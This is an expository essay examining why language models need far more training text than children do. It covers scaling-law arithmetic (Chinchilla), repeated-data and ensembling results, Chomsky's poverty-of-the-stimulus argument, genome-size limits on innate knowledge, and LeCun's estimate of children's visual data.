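Researchers also disagree about how often a model may repeat its training text. BabyLM's organisers at first set no limit, reasoning that people remember what they hear and can keep learning from the memory. The retrospective analysis criticises them for not justifying this. Raviv and colleagues cite evidence that the brain reactivates recent experience during sleep, which makes some repetition plausible but does not establish that an infant's brain goes over a day's speech 25 times.

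Other critics doubt the minimal pair test. People can tell that a single sentence is ungrammatical without seeing a correct version beside it, so a test that always supplies the correct version is easier for models. Some researchers also argue that the probability a model gives to a sentence depends mostly on the sentence's meaning. Minimal pairs partly answer this objection, because the two sentences about the dogs mean the same thing and any effect of meaning should largely cancel out. The first objection is harder to answer. A model passes by giving the correct form a higher probability, which shows less than a child does by producing that form in conversation.

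*Baby Scale* offers more direct evidence that the models do not learn as children do. If they did, the words that a model predicts poorly should be the ones that children learn late. The paper found that the models' predictions were no better a guide to when children learn a word than how often the word occurs.

These are strong objections to using small models as a theory of how children acquire language. They matter less here, where the experiments are used only to find out how much text a model needs for a given ability. They still matter, because borrowed knowledge and lenient tests both make the small models look more efficient than they are.

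### How much of the gap is about language

The gap for grammar is much smaller than the headline ratio. Suppose a model needed 10 billion words, a hundred times BabyLM's limit, to match people on grammar. That would still be about 200 times the 50 million words after which children process syntax much as adults do, but it would be less than a thousandth of the text in Llama 3's training data. On any plausible reading of the experiments, large models use nearly all of their training text to learn things other than grammar.

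Much of the rest goes towards knowledge, including specialist subjects that no five-year-old has studied. But a five-year-old knows that ice cream melts, that a hidden toy still exists and that her brother will be cross if she breaks his toy. Small models trained on a child's quantity of language are weak on this kind of knowledge. DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, a Turkish article based on a report in *WIRED*, gives a similar view from Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT, who says that current models are good at capturing patterns in data but do not develop common sense, social understanding and physical reasoning as a baby does.

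Premise 2 is therefore false in the form that the headline ratio depends on. A large model's trillions of words give it a range of knowledge that no child has, and we cannot tell from word counts alone how many of those words go towards the abilities that children and models share. A smaller gap remains for grammar and the sounds of words. The gap may be much larger for common sense, but word counts measure it poorly because children learn much of what they know about things like ice cream from direct experience.

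## How much of the gap comes from model size and training method

Premise 3 attributes the data gap to a weakness in how models learn. But until recently, developers had little reason to make models use text economically. Web pages were cheap and computing time was expensive, so developers usually improved a model by giving it more new text rather than getting more out of each page. That is changing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for training grows fourfold. If models need so much text mainly because developers kept them small and showed them each page once, then larger models and more computation should close most of the gap.

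### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known way to estimate the effect of size comes from the team behind DeepMind's Chinchilla. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. They fitted this scaling law to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

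- L is the loss, the average penalty per token for poor predictions.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens it trains on.
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data.
- A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the training runs.

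The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With b at 0.28, ten times as much text cuts the data term roughly in half.

The formula adds the size and data terms, so a larger model can compensate for having less text. But even an infinitely large model would eliminate only the size term, so how much it could reduce the data needed depends on how large that term was initially.

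For a compute-optimal model, which has the lowest loss possible for its training computation, there is a simple answer. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget, making the model 1% larger means giving it about 1% less text. The larger size lowers the size term by about a% of its value, and the lost text raises the data term by about b% of its value. At the best split these two changes cancel out:

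a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term. Now let N become infinite, so that the size term disappears, and cut the text to a smaller amount, D′, until the loss is back where it started. The new data term must equal the old size and data terms together:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The published constants give a saving of 1.82^3.57, or a factor of about 8.5. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt 240 of the original data points from a published graph and found that these constants fit them poorly. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding made the fit worse. The corrected exponents, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, give a factor of about 7.1. Both results are close to the factor of ten that Patel gives in *The data black hole at the center of AI*.

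### Small models trained on a lot of text

Patel states his result only for compute-optimal models, which have about 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers often train smaller models on far more tokens per parameter, because smaller models cost less to run. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the amount used for Llama 3, has almost 1,900 tokens per parameter.

For that model, the published constants give a size term of 0.175 and a data term of 0.084, so most of the avoidable loss comes from the model's small size. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so it could reach the same loss with a data term of 0.259, the sum of the two. That takes only about 270 billion tokens, 55 times fewer. The table repeats both calculations with other fits, including one from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, which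 is based on a different collection of web text.

| Constants | Saving for a compute-optimal model | Saving for 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 8.5 | 55 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 8.5 | 78 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 7.1 | 166 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7.1 | 160 |

The results for the small model vary because 15 trillion tokens is thirty times the largest amount in the original experiments, and extrapolating that far magnifies the effect of small differences in b.

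So Patel's factor of ten is too low for many of the models people use. Much of the text used to train a small model makes up for its size, which is a commercial choice and is weak evidence of how well the model learns. But even a 166-fold saving is only about two orders of magnitude, while the gap is four or five. Llama 3 was trained on 110,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered. A 55-fold saving would reduce that ratio to about 2,000, and a 166-fold saving would reduce it to about 700.

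### Why the formula is unreliable at a child's scale

The formula summarises results from models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, each trained in a single pass over 5 to 500 billion tokens. A child's 100 million words are about 130 million tokens, and the smallest of those training sets is nearly forty times larger. An infinitely large model is even further outside the range the formula covers.

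The formula already fits poorly near the edge of its data. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five models from their main fit. All five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of models trained with similar computation. A model the size of a brain, trained on the words a child hears, would have about a millionth of a token per parameter. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula's predictions got worse the more a model's computation differed from that of the models used to fit it.

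Patel says different constants would not change the nature of his result, and the compute-optimal column supports this. But a different formula might change it. *Skaling* (2026) tested one in which model size and data interact instead of contributing separately. In one test, its error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's, but in another it was barely more accurate.

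### Synapses and parameters

The 2026 essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, published on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the gap does not come from weak learning. It argues partly from the size of the brain, which has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. That is about fifteen times the rumoured 10 trillion parameters of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, one of the largest models. Developers have been limited mainly by computation, whereas an animal's lifespan limits how much experience it can learn from, so evolution had reason to build a very large network that learns from very little data.

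Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to. One study found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a single detailed simulated neuron, which suggests that counting synapses underestimates the brain's size in parameters. However, much of that detail may do nothing useful. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who disagrees with the essay, compares the neuron to a transistor, which takes 22 parameters to describe physically but works in a computer as an on-off switch.

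If one synapse counts as one parameter, the Chinchilla formula predicts a modest saving in text. A compute-optimal model made fifteen times larger could reach the same loss with about a quarter of the text. Counting each synapse as a thousand parameters would not help much, because even an infinitely large model would need about a seventh or an eighth of the text. Size could explain the whole gap only if the brain followed a different scaling law, as Patel concludes. The essay's explanation therefore relies heavily on its other claims, especially that developers can save data by using more computation on each example.

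Model size may explain more of the gap in Patel's driving example. According to the essay, the computer in current Tesla cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The teenager's brain has more than 4,000 times that many synapses. Tesla and Waymo can train with large simulators in data centres, but the network that steers the car has to fit on the car's computer. If driving follows a scaling law like Chinchilla's, a network that small needs far more data than a large one to drive equally well.

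### Repeating the same text

The simplest way to substitute computation for data is to train on the same text repeatedly. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes work nearly as well as the same total amount of new text, which cuts the text needed by almost a factor of four. Further passes help less and less. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains that, under Muennighoff's formula, no number of repetitions can make a text more useful than a fixed multiple of its original length in new text.

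More recently, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* by comparing each model trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained only on new text. On the second pass, a repeated token was worth 87% to 102% of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes in models with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in models with 300. At half value, five passes through a text are worth about as much as three times that amount of new text, and ten passes about as much as five and a half times.

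Larger models can tolerate less repetition of the same data. When every model trained on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. Chai and Xiong also predict that for half a billion tokens, the best model their method could produce would have only 164 million parameters. Using more computation to enlarge that model or make more passes would raise the loss. This complicates the comparison with the brain, which is an enormous network that learns from very little data.

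### Training with unlimited computation

Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they trained models on 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, which is close to what a young person hears. With standard training, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfit, meaning it learned peculiarities of the training text that did not help it predict new text.

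But they also found that increasing weight decay remedied this. Developers normally use some weight decay, which keeps pulling a model's parameters towards zero during training and makes it harder for the model to memorise particular passages. The largest models needed about thirty times the usual amount. With this change, loss kept falling as the models grew, and faster than the Chinchilla formula would predict. Standard training would have needed 2.09 times as much text to match the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way. Extrapolating to infinite model size raised that factor only to 2.29.

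Kim and colleagues gained more by training several models separately and averaging their predictions (ensembling). Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75, and extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models gave a factor of 5.17. The standard training in this comparison already included repeated passes over the data, so these savings are in addition to those from repetition. The final model also need not take much computation to run. When they trained one small model on text generated by an ensemble of eight, it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

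Their largest saving in training data is 17.5-fold, in mathematics. They took a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. However, the single model used another team's settings. Simply updating the parameters after smaller batches of text raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, so part of the 17.5-fold saving probably comes from comparing against a poorly tuned model.

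A later result, from qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), goes further with about as much language as a child receives. An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, reportedly matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. The tenfold reduction in data is the developers' own figure.

### Generated text, cellular automata and recursion

Other methods create extra training material. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, developers find pairs of related documents in a collection, train a model to write one from the other, and use it to generate new documents for the main training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on up to a trillion tokens. The method worked better than repeating the original text with the same amount of computation. *Continually self-improving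 AI* (2026) reports that it closed up to 60% of the performance gap between a model trained on repeated text and one with access to twenty times as much distinct text.

The first doubling of a collection of text usually helps about as much as a later doubling that adds far more text. If each doubling helped equally, 60% of the benefit of having twenty times as much text would equal the benefit of having about six times as much, not twelve.

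A more unusual method first trains the model on cellular automata, which contain no language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step, each according to a rule about its neighbours. To predict the next step, the model has to work out the rule from earlier steps, which might prepare it to find patterns in text. The LessWrong essay cites results in which models trained first on these grids then learned from text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster.

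The benefit has not held up well. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, but it disappeared when they chose better starting values for the numbers that represent each token. With total computation held equal, training on the grids never beat training on ordinary text, even when there were only 100 million tokens of text to repeat. The grids did help as extra training on top of 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not on top of a billion. They may therefore help a model that gets only as much language as a child does, though Stern and colleagues do not say how much data they would save.

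Recursive transformers change the model instead of the training material. A transformer, the usual design for language models, passes text through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. A recursive transformer passes text through the same layer repeatedly, so developers can add computation without adding parameters that might overfit. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, found that recursion raised the average score on three language tests from 45.1 to 45.8 with 10 million words, and from 63.5 to 63.9 with 100 million. They don't report a saving in data, but ten times as much text raised the standard models' score by about 18 points, so a gain of less than one point is probably worth about 10% more text.

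Their experiments with standard models also show that the best size depends on the ability tested. Grammar scores levelled off fairly early as the models grew, while knowledge of the properties of things kept improving across much of the size range, especially in models trained on 50 or 100 million words.

### How far the savings add up

Many of these factors overlap, so they can't all simply be multiplied together. Kim and colleagues' factor of 5.17, for example, already includes the effects of infinite model size and repeated text. A generous estimate would multiply the largest saving from size, 166, by the tenfold saving from Slowrun, even though this counts some of the benefit of size twice. The result, 1,660, would reduce the ratio of 110,000 between Llama 3 and a 13-year-old to just under 70.

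This estimate combines an extrapolation with a self-reported result, so the true remainder could be much larger. It could also be smaller if developers find better training methods, which they have only recently started looking for. Some of the remainder is due to Llama 3's wider range of subjects. Size and training method could plausibly account for two or three of the five orders of magnitude. If so, the whole ratio greatly overstates how weakly language models learn.

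### Whether repetition makes the comparison fairer

Byrnes objects to counting repetition as an improvement in data efficiency when comparing models with people. He accepts that repetition is useful to a developer with plenty of computation and little data. But he argues that in people, replay takes the place of new experience, because someone replaying yesterday's conversation in his head pays little attention to what is going on around him. A fair comparison would therefore count everything a model processes, including repeats.

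Byrnes makes the same point about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, which learned by playing 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest internally, he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns.

This objection applies to most of the savings above. Kim and colleagues' ensemble of five large models goes through its text about 80 times in total at the settings they recommend. The objection also applies to agents that practise inside a learned simulation of their surroundings. The LessWrong essay cites Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play and beat earlier systems that had used a hundred times as much data. Dreamer 4 practised in imagined games, and Byrnes would count that practice.

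His objection is weaker against the data saved by using a larger model, because a larger model can reach the same loss with less text even if it reads everything once. For the other savings, distinct text is still the right measure of how much language a model needs, but total processing is more useful for judging whether models and brains learn in the same way. Repetition and ensembling make models look less efficient when we count total processing.

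Byrnes concedes that the brain could coherently be seen as an enormous language model, but he does not believe it. Brains keep learning throughout life, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. He also proposes a comparison with equal data, in which a general learning program gets the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours of driving practice. He says no known program would then drive as well as a person, however much computation it had. The essay's author agrees that some ideas are still missing but thinks they will resemble existing methods. He gives a roughly 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of a current game-playing program, with a few familiar additions, could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving experience.

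## What children inherit through their genes

A language model starts training with random parameters, whereas natural selection has shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years. Part of what looks like fast learning in children may therefore come from a prior, which is whatever a learner favours or assumes before it sees the data. Genes clearly matter, since chimpanzees raised in human homes have heard much the same talk as children do, and none has learned to speak a language. It is harder to say whether genes supply knowledge, which would leave a child with less to learn than a model, or the better way of learning that premise 3 requires.

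### The poverty of the stimulus

Noam Chomsky made the best-known case that children inherit knowledge of language. He argued that the speech children hear contains too little information to explain the grammar they end up with. Linguists call this argument the poverty of the stimulus. The standard example is how English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question. They move the auxiliary, a helping verb such as "can", "has" or "will", to the front, so "The boy can read" becomes "Can the boy read?"

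A child who hears many such questions could settle on either of two rules: move the first auxiliary in the sentence, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results only when another auxiliary comes before the main one, as in "The boy who has talked can read":

- Main-clause rule: Can the boy who has talked read?
- First-auxiliary rule: Has the boy who talked can read?

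Bayes' rule shows why simple questions cannot settle the matter. It updates the odds that a learner gives to one rule over the other after each sentence:

new odds = old odds × P(sentence | main-clause rule) / P(sentence | first-auxiliary rule)

Both rules predict "Can the boy read?" equally well, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay the same however many such questions the child hears. A child who starts with even odds keeps them, but one who starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the main-clause rule will probably form the harder question correctly the first time she needs it. Chomsky concluded that children must start with such a bias, and that it is specific to language.

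The argument depends on how rare the revealing sentences are. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites a count that puts them below 0.1% of the sentences in speech to children. But at about five words per sentence, the Denver average of 23 million words by age five comes to 4.6 million sentences, and 0.1% of those would be 4,600, or two or three a day. Children might also learn from indirect evidence, such as other constructions in which English treats a group of words as a unit. A good match between children's expectations and grammar need not come from genes for grammar, since languages also change over generations to suit the people who learn them.

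### What small models show about Chomsky's argument

Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, tested the argument by giving a child's quantity of language to networks with no grammar built in. They trained two types of network on 9.6 million words of North American adults' speech to children, then checked which of six versions of each question the networks gave the highest probability. More than 70% of the time, the networks favoured a version that depended at least partly on word order. The correct version was favoured second least often. The networks did well on many other tests of grammar, so they had learned a good deal of English.

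Yang and colleagues made the test stricter by deleting the sentences that directly demonstrate the correct rules. They also tested other constructions that linguists cite in support of Chomsky's argument. One is the choice of "herself" over "himself" in "The boy said the girl likes herself". Another is the rule that a question word cannot move out of certain phrases, called islands, which is why nobody asks "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" The table gives the results for transformers, which would score 50% by guessing. The collection of 100 million words still contained the sentences that directly demonstrate the rules. The last two columns give children's scores from earlier studies.

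| Construction | 10 million words | 50 million words | 100 million words | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 38% (about 3 to 4½) | 80% (about 4½ to 6) |
| "Herself" and "himself" | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 57.5% (4 to 4½) | 89.4% (6 to 6½) |
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 55–67% (3 to 4) | 78–93% (4 to 5) |

The models improved on islands and reflexives between 10 and 50 million words, even though direct examples had been deleted from their training text. Ordinary speech and simple books therefore contain more evidence about grammar than the strongest versions of Chomsky's argument allow. But the models' accuracy on yes/no questions stayed close to chance at every size, and restoring the deleted sentences made no consistent difference. The children's tasks involved speaking or acting out sentences, so their scores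 are not directly comparable with the models' (38% is not "below chance", for example). Even so, children went from frequent errors to mostly correct questions within a couple of years, while the models did not improve on these questions with ten times as much text.

GPT-5.4, a large model from OpenAI, scored over 90% on every part of the same test. A network can therefore learn these rules from text if it gets enough, but Chomsky's claim was about the amount that children get. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) concludes that small models have neither refuted the poverty of the stimulus nor shown that innate grammar is necessary. That seems right, since the networks that failed lacked both an innate grammar and any idea of what a speaker was asking about.

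Yang and colleagues also tried giving models a prior. Training a model to attend to words according to each sentence's grammatical structure gave the best results on broad tests of grammar. This helped with questions and reflexives but not with islands. Early practice on matching brackets, combined with a memory that favoured recent words at first, helped more with islands. None of these biases helped with everything, at least when models were trained on 10 million words.

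### Children who receive little language

Many deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign invent a system of gestures, known as homesign, that is more consistent than the gestures their parents use. When schools for deaf children opened in Nicaragua in the late 1970s and brought homesigners together, the pupils created a new language, Nicaraguan Sign Language, which younger children made more regular after they arrived. Children can evidently add structure that their input lacks. But they do not inherit a finished language, because homesign falls well short of a full language and Nicaraguan Sign Language needed a community and several years of new pupils to develop.

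### Core knowledge

Children may also inherit expectations about the physical and social world. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposes that infants start with a few systems of core knowledge, which cover objects, agents and their goals, number, and the geometry of places. The object system leads an infant to expect that a ball will hold together as it moves, travel along an unbroken path, and move another ball only by touching it. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which infants look longer at events that violate these expectations.

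Infants a few months old have already had time to learn from looking around, which makes it hard to tell which of their abilities are innate. Researchers can avoid this problem with newly hatched chicks, because they can control everything a chick sees. The chicks recognise partly hidden objects with almost no visual experience, which shows that a brain can develop such abilities without much learning, though it does not prove that human infants do. If Spelke is right, children, unlike models trained only on text, do not need words to learn that a hidden toy still exists.

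### What fits in the genome

The size of the genome limits how much knowledge anyone can inherit. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 0.75 gigabytes

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, counting a whole byte for each base. Two bits per base are enough, and the smaller figure of about 750 megabytes makes his argument stronger. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so recording just one bit about the strength of each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. A full wiring diagram would also have to record which cells each synapse connects. Identifying one of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, which brings the total to at least 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

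Genes therefore cannot contain the equivalent of a trained model's parameters. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). But genes can hold rules for wiring a brain, and a single rule about which cell types connect to which can determine billions of synapses. Zador points out that spiders hunt without lessons and foals walk within hours of birth. He thinks animals owe much of their ability to inherited wiring and less to clever learning, so a small genome can still provide a lot of innate skill.

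Patel adds that only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins. Counting only that part would leave about 7.5 to 15 megabytes, which is too strict a limit because other stretches of DNA control when and where genes are active. Even 7.5 megabytes would be plenty for what Chomsky had in mind, since Mollica and Piantadosi estimated all of English grammar at under a thousand bits, about a six-millionth of the genome. The genome is therefore too small for children to inherit a library's worth of text, but its size doesn't rule out an inherited preference for the main-clause rule.

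The genome also has ample room to specify a good learning method. The code that defines and trains a language model can take up less than a megabyte, while the finished model's parameters may take up terabytes. Similarly, genes could specify the brain's architecture, its rules for strengthening and weakening synapses, and its reward signals, while experience determines the strengths of individual synapses.

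Patel thinks evolution's main discoveries were of this kind, including hyperparameters, the settings that control how a network learns, and loss functions, which define what the learning tries to reduce. On Patel's podcast, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued that the loss functions mattered more. In its main stage of training, a language model has a single loss function, which penalizes poor predictions of the next token. Evolution could have given the brain many, including rewards for novelty, for company and for avoiding pain. Newborns, for example, prefer to look at faces, so they start collecting information about people straight away without inheriting any facts about them. The proposal is plausible but hard to test, because nobody has a complete list of the brain's reward signals.

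### How much a prior helps people play a game

An experiment with video games gives some idea of what prior knowledge is worth. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink monster, and takes a key to a door. The players received no explanation of the goal. They finished the original game in 1.8 minutes on average. The researchers then changed how the game looked while keeping its layout and solution the same, with 120 new players for each version:

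- Replacing objects and ladders with plain coloured blocks raised the time to 4.3 minutes. Only 42 players now reached the key before the door, which nearly everyone had done in the original.
- Giving objects misleading appearances, such as ice creams in place of spikes, raised it to 6.1 minutes.
- Scattering decoy blocks around the screen, so that the real objects no longer stood out, raised it to 7.7 minutes.
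- Hiding all the visual cues at once raised it to 20 minutes. Players died 40 times on average, up from about three, and moved around almost at random.

The last figure may be an underestimate, because many players gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep people playing. The players could also still use some of what they already knew, since objects still fell down and the left arrow key still moved the character left.

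People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish a simpler game, and about 6,500 once the researchers had disguised its objects. A learning program built to seek novelty needed about 4 million for either version. The disguise cut people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold, which still leaves a large advantage unexplained. Some of it must come from knowledge that the disguise did not remove, such as how to steer a character.

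The players were adults, however, so the experiment cannot separate what they were born with from what they had learned. They learned about ladders, keys and doors from other people and from using them, so part of the advantage that Dubey and colleagues measured is inherited culture.

Developers can also give a program prior knowledge directly. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) describes a game-playing program, EMPA, whose built-in ideas about objects, agents and their interactions resemble Spelke's core knowledge. It learned new games in minutes and closely matched people's learning efficiency on 90 of them. Its designers chose ideas that suit this type of game, so the result shows how valuable the right prior knowledge can be, but not where people get theirs.

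### Giving a network a prior for language

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried something similar with language. They started from a Bayesian model that favours languages with short descriptions. The languages were artificial, such as the set of strings AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. To transfer the preference to a neural network, they repeated the following steps for thousands of these languages:

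1. Choose a language at random, with simpler ones more likely.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on a few strings from that language.
3. Test the copy on other strings from the same language.
4. Adjust the original network's starting parameters so that a new copy would learn the language better.

They then tested the network on 56 languages that were new to it. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model to do equally well, while the specially prepared network was nearly as efficient as the Bayesian model.

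The advantage nearly disappeared on real English. After training on 8.5 million words of parents' speech, the prepared network had a perplexity of 19.67, against 19.75 for the ordinary one (lower is better). With half the text, the scores were 22.7 and 23.4. Based on how much the ordinary network improved when the text doubled, the prior helped about as much as 13% more text at the smaller size and less than 2% more at the larger. The prior did help with repeated structures such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", which resemble patterns in the artificial languages. A prior saves data when it fits the task, and this one fitted the artificial languages much better than English.

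Critics dispute whether the network acquired a prior. Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, argue that the procedure only gives the network a good starting point, which helps as long as training stops early. When they trained it for longer, it overfitted. They also tested it on a language in which each string is a run of As followed by an equal number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with up to 16 of each letter, the network scored perfectly on the original test, which considers only the 25 most common strings. It could count up to 38 but failed on longer strings, whereas the Bayesian model had learned the rule for any length. Goodale (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that preparing a network on one well-chosen language could help as much as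 preparing it on 5,000, apparently because the network gained useful mechanisms such as counters. Evolution could plausibly supply a circuit for counting, whether or not it should be called a prior.

### Whether evolution was the pre-training

A common reply to Patel is that evolution was humanity's version of pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous collection of text. On this view, comparing a child's tens of millions of words with a model's trillions is unfair, because the child's brain was already shaped by evolution, an even longer process than pre-training.

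This is a reasonable explanation of the gap, but it doesn't refute the claim that children learn more efficiently than models. If evolution gave children a better architecture, better learning rules or better reward signals, then they are better learners for that reason, and premise 3 is correct about the difference between children and models.

Someone who denies the difference would have to show that evolution supplied mainly the kind of knowledge that models get from text. The genome has no room for most of that knowledge, and natural selection could not have prepared anyone for tax law or Python. Patel also replies that even if a model's first trillions of words only make up for what evolution gave humans, the trained model should then learn new skills as efficiently as an educated person does. Instead, he says, developers still need hundreds of experts for each skill. His reply weakens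 the explanation that children simply have a head start in language, although an educated person also brings years of schooling to a new skill.

If models learn inefficiently because they lack priors that evolution happened to produce, developers might be able to supply those priors, as EMPA's designers did for a narrow range of games.

A head start in knowledge is most plausible for grammar, because a preference that takes very little space in the genome could replace a great deal of text. Whether this preference would count against premise 3 depends on how widely it applies. It is a head start in language if it helps only with sentences, but part of a better way of learning if it also helps people find the structure in music, plans and computer programs.

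## Sensory experience and action

Word counts leave out most of what a child takes in. A toddler who hears "Mind the step" can usually see the step, and may have fallen down it before. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that children receive more data than language models once we count what they see. If he is right, there is no gap for premise 3 to explain.

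### LeCun's calculation

In slides for a lecture at Harvard in March 2024, LeCun (2024) compared a language model's training text with what reaches a child's brain through the eyes in the first four years:

- Model: 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes per token = 20 terabytes
- Child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second = about 1,150 terabytes

On these figures, the child has received more than fifty times as much data as the model. LeCun gave the same estimate on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) and added that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish the model's training text.

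A more recent version of the argument is more modest. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* estimates all the text on the internet at about 100 terabytes, and what a four-year-old has seen at about the same. The child's total implies about 2 megabytes a second, rather than the earlier 20, which comes to 115 terabytes over 16,000 hours. A training set of 20 to 30 trillion tokens, at three bytes each, is 60 to 90 terabytes. Even a rough tie would be striking, since the model gets about 100,000 times as many words as the child.

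### How much of what children see is information

Raw byte counts overstate how much there is to learn from vision. At LeCun's original rate, a child who stares at a kitchen wall for ten seconds receives 200 megabytes, but she learns almost nothing new in the last nine. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar colours, and each moment looks much like the one before. Streaming services use this redundancy to compress video several hundredfold with little visible loss.

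Text is redundant too, but less so. In the Chinchilla formula, a perfect model would still have a loss of 1.69 nats per token, or about 2.4 bits. LeCun counts 16 bits per token, so he overstates the information in the text by a factor of six or seven.

Neuroscientists have published much lower estimates for vision. Kristin Koch and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, recorded signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that people use about 10 bits a second when they type, play video games or memorise cards.

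| Estimate | Rate | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 2024 slides | 20 megabytes a second | 1,150 terabytes |
| LeCun's argument with the lower rate | 2 megabytes a second | 115 terabytes |
| Koch and colleagues, for one eye | 1.25 megabytes a second | 72 terabytes |
| Zheng and Meister | 10 bits a second | 72 megabytes |

The highest total is 16 million times the lowest. Koch and colleagues estimated how much information leaves the eye, much of which is still repetitive. Zheng and Meister estimated how much information people act on, which is probably too strict a measure here, since a child may learn from a scene without acting on it. Nobody has measured how much information a child's brain could use to improve its picture of the world, which is the relevant amount.

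LeCun's slides also equate the 16,000 hours with half an hour of uploads to YouTube. Developers therefore have plenty of video, which makes it hard to explain children's learning by volume alone. LeCun proposes changing how machines learn from video. In his method, JEPA, a model predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel, according to The Next Web. Although his calculation seems to undermine premise 3, his proposal suggests that he too thinks the learner needs to improve.

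### Language without sight

LeCun counts only data from the optic nerve, so his total for a child blind from birth would be close to zero. If visual data explained how children manage with so few words, blind children should need far more language than sighted children. Patel makes this objection in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, and studies of blind children largely support him.

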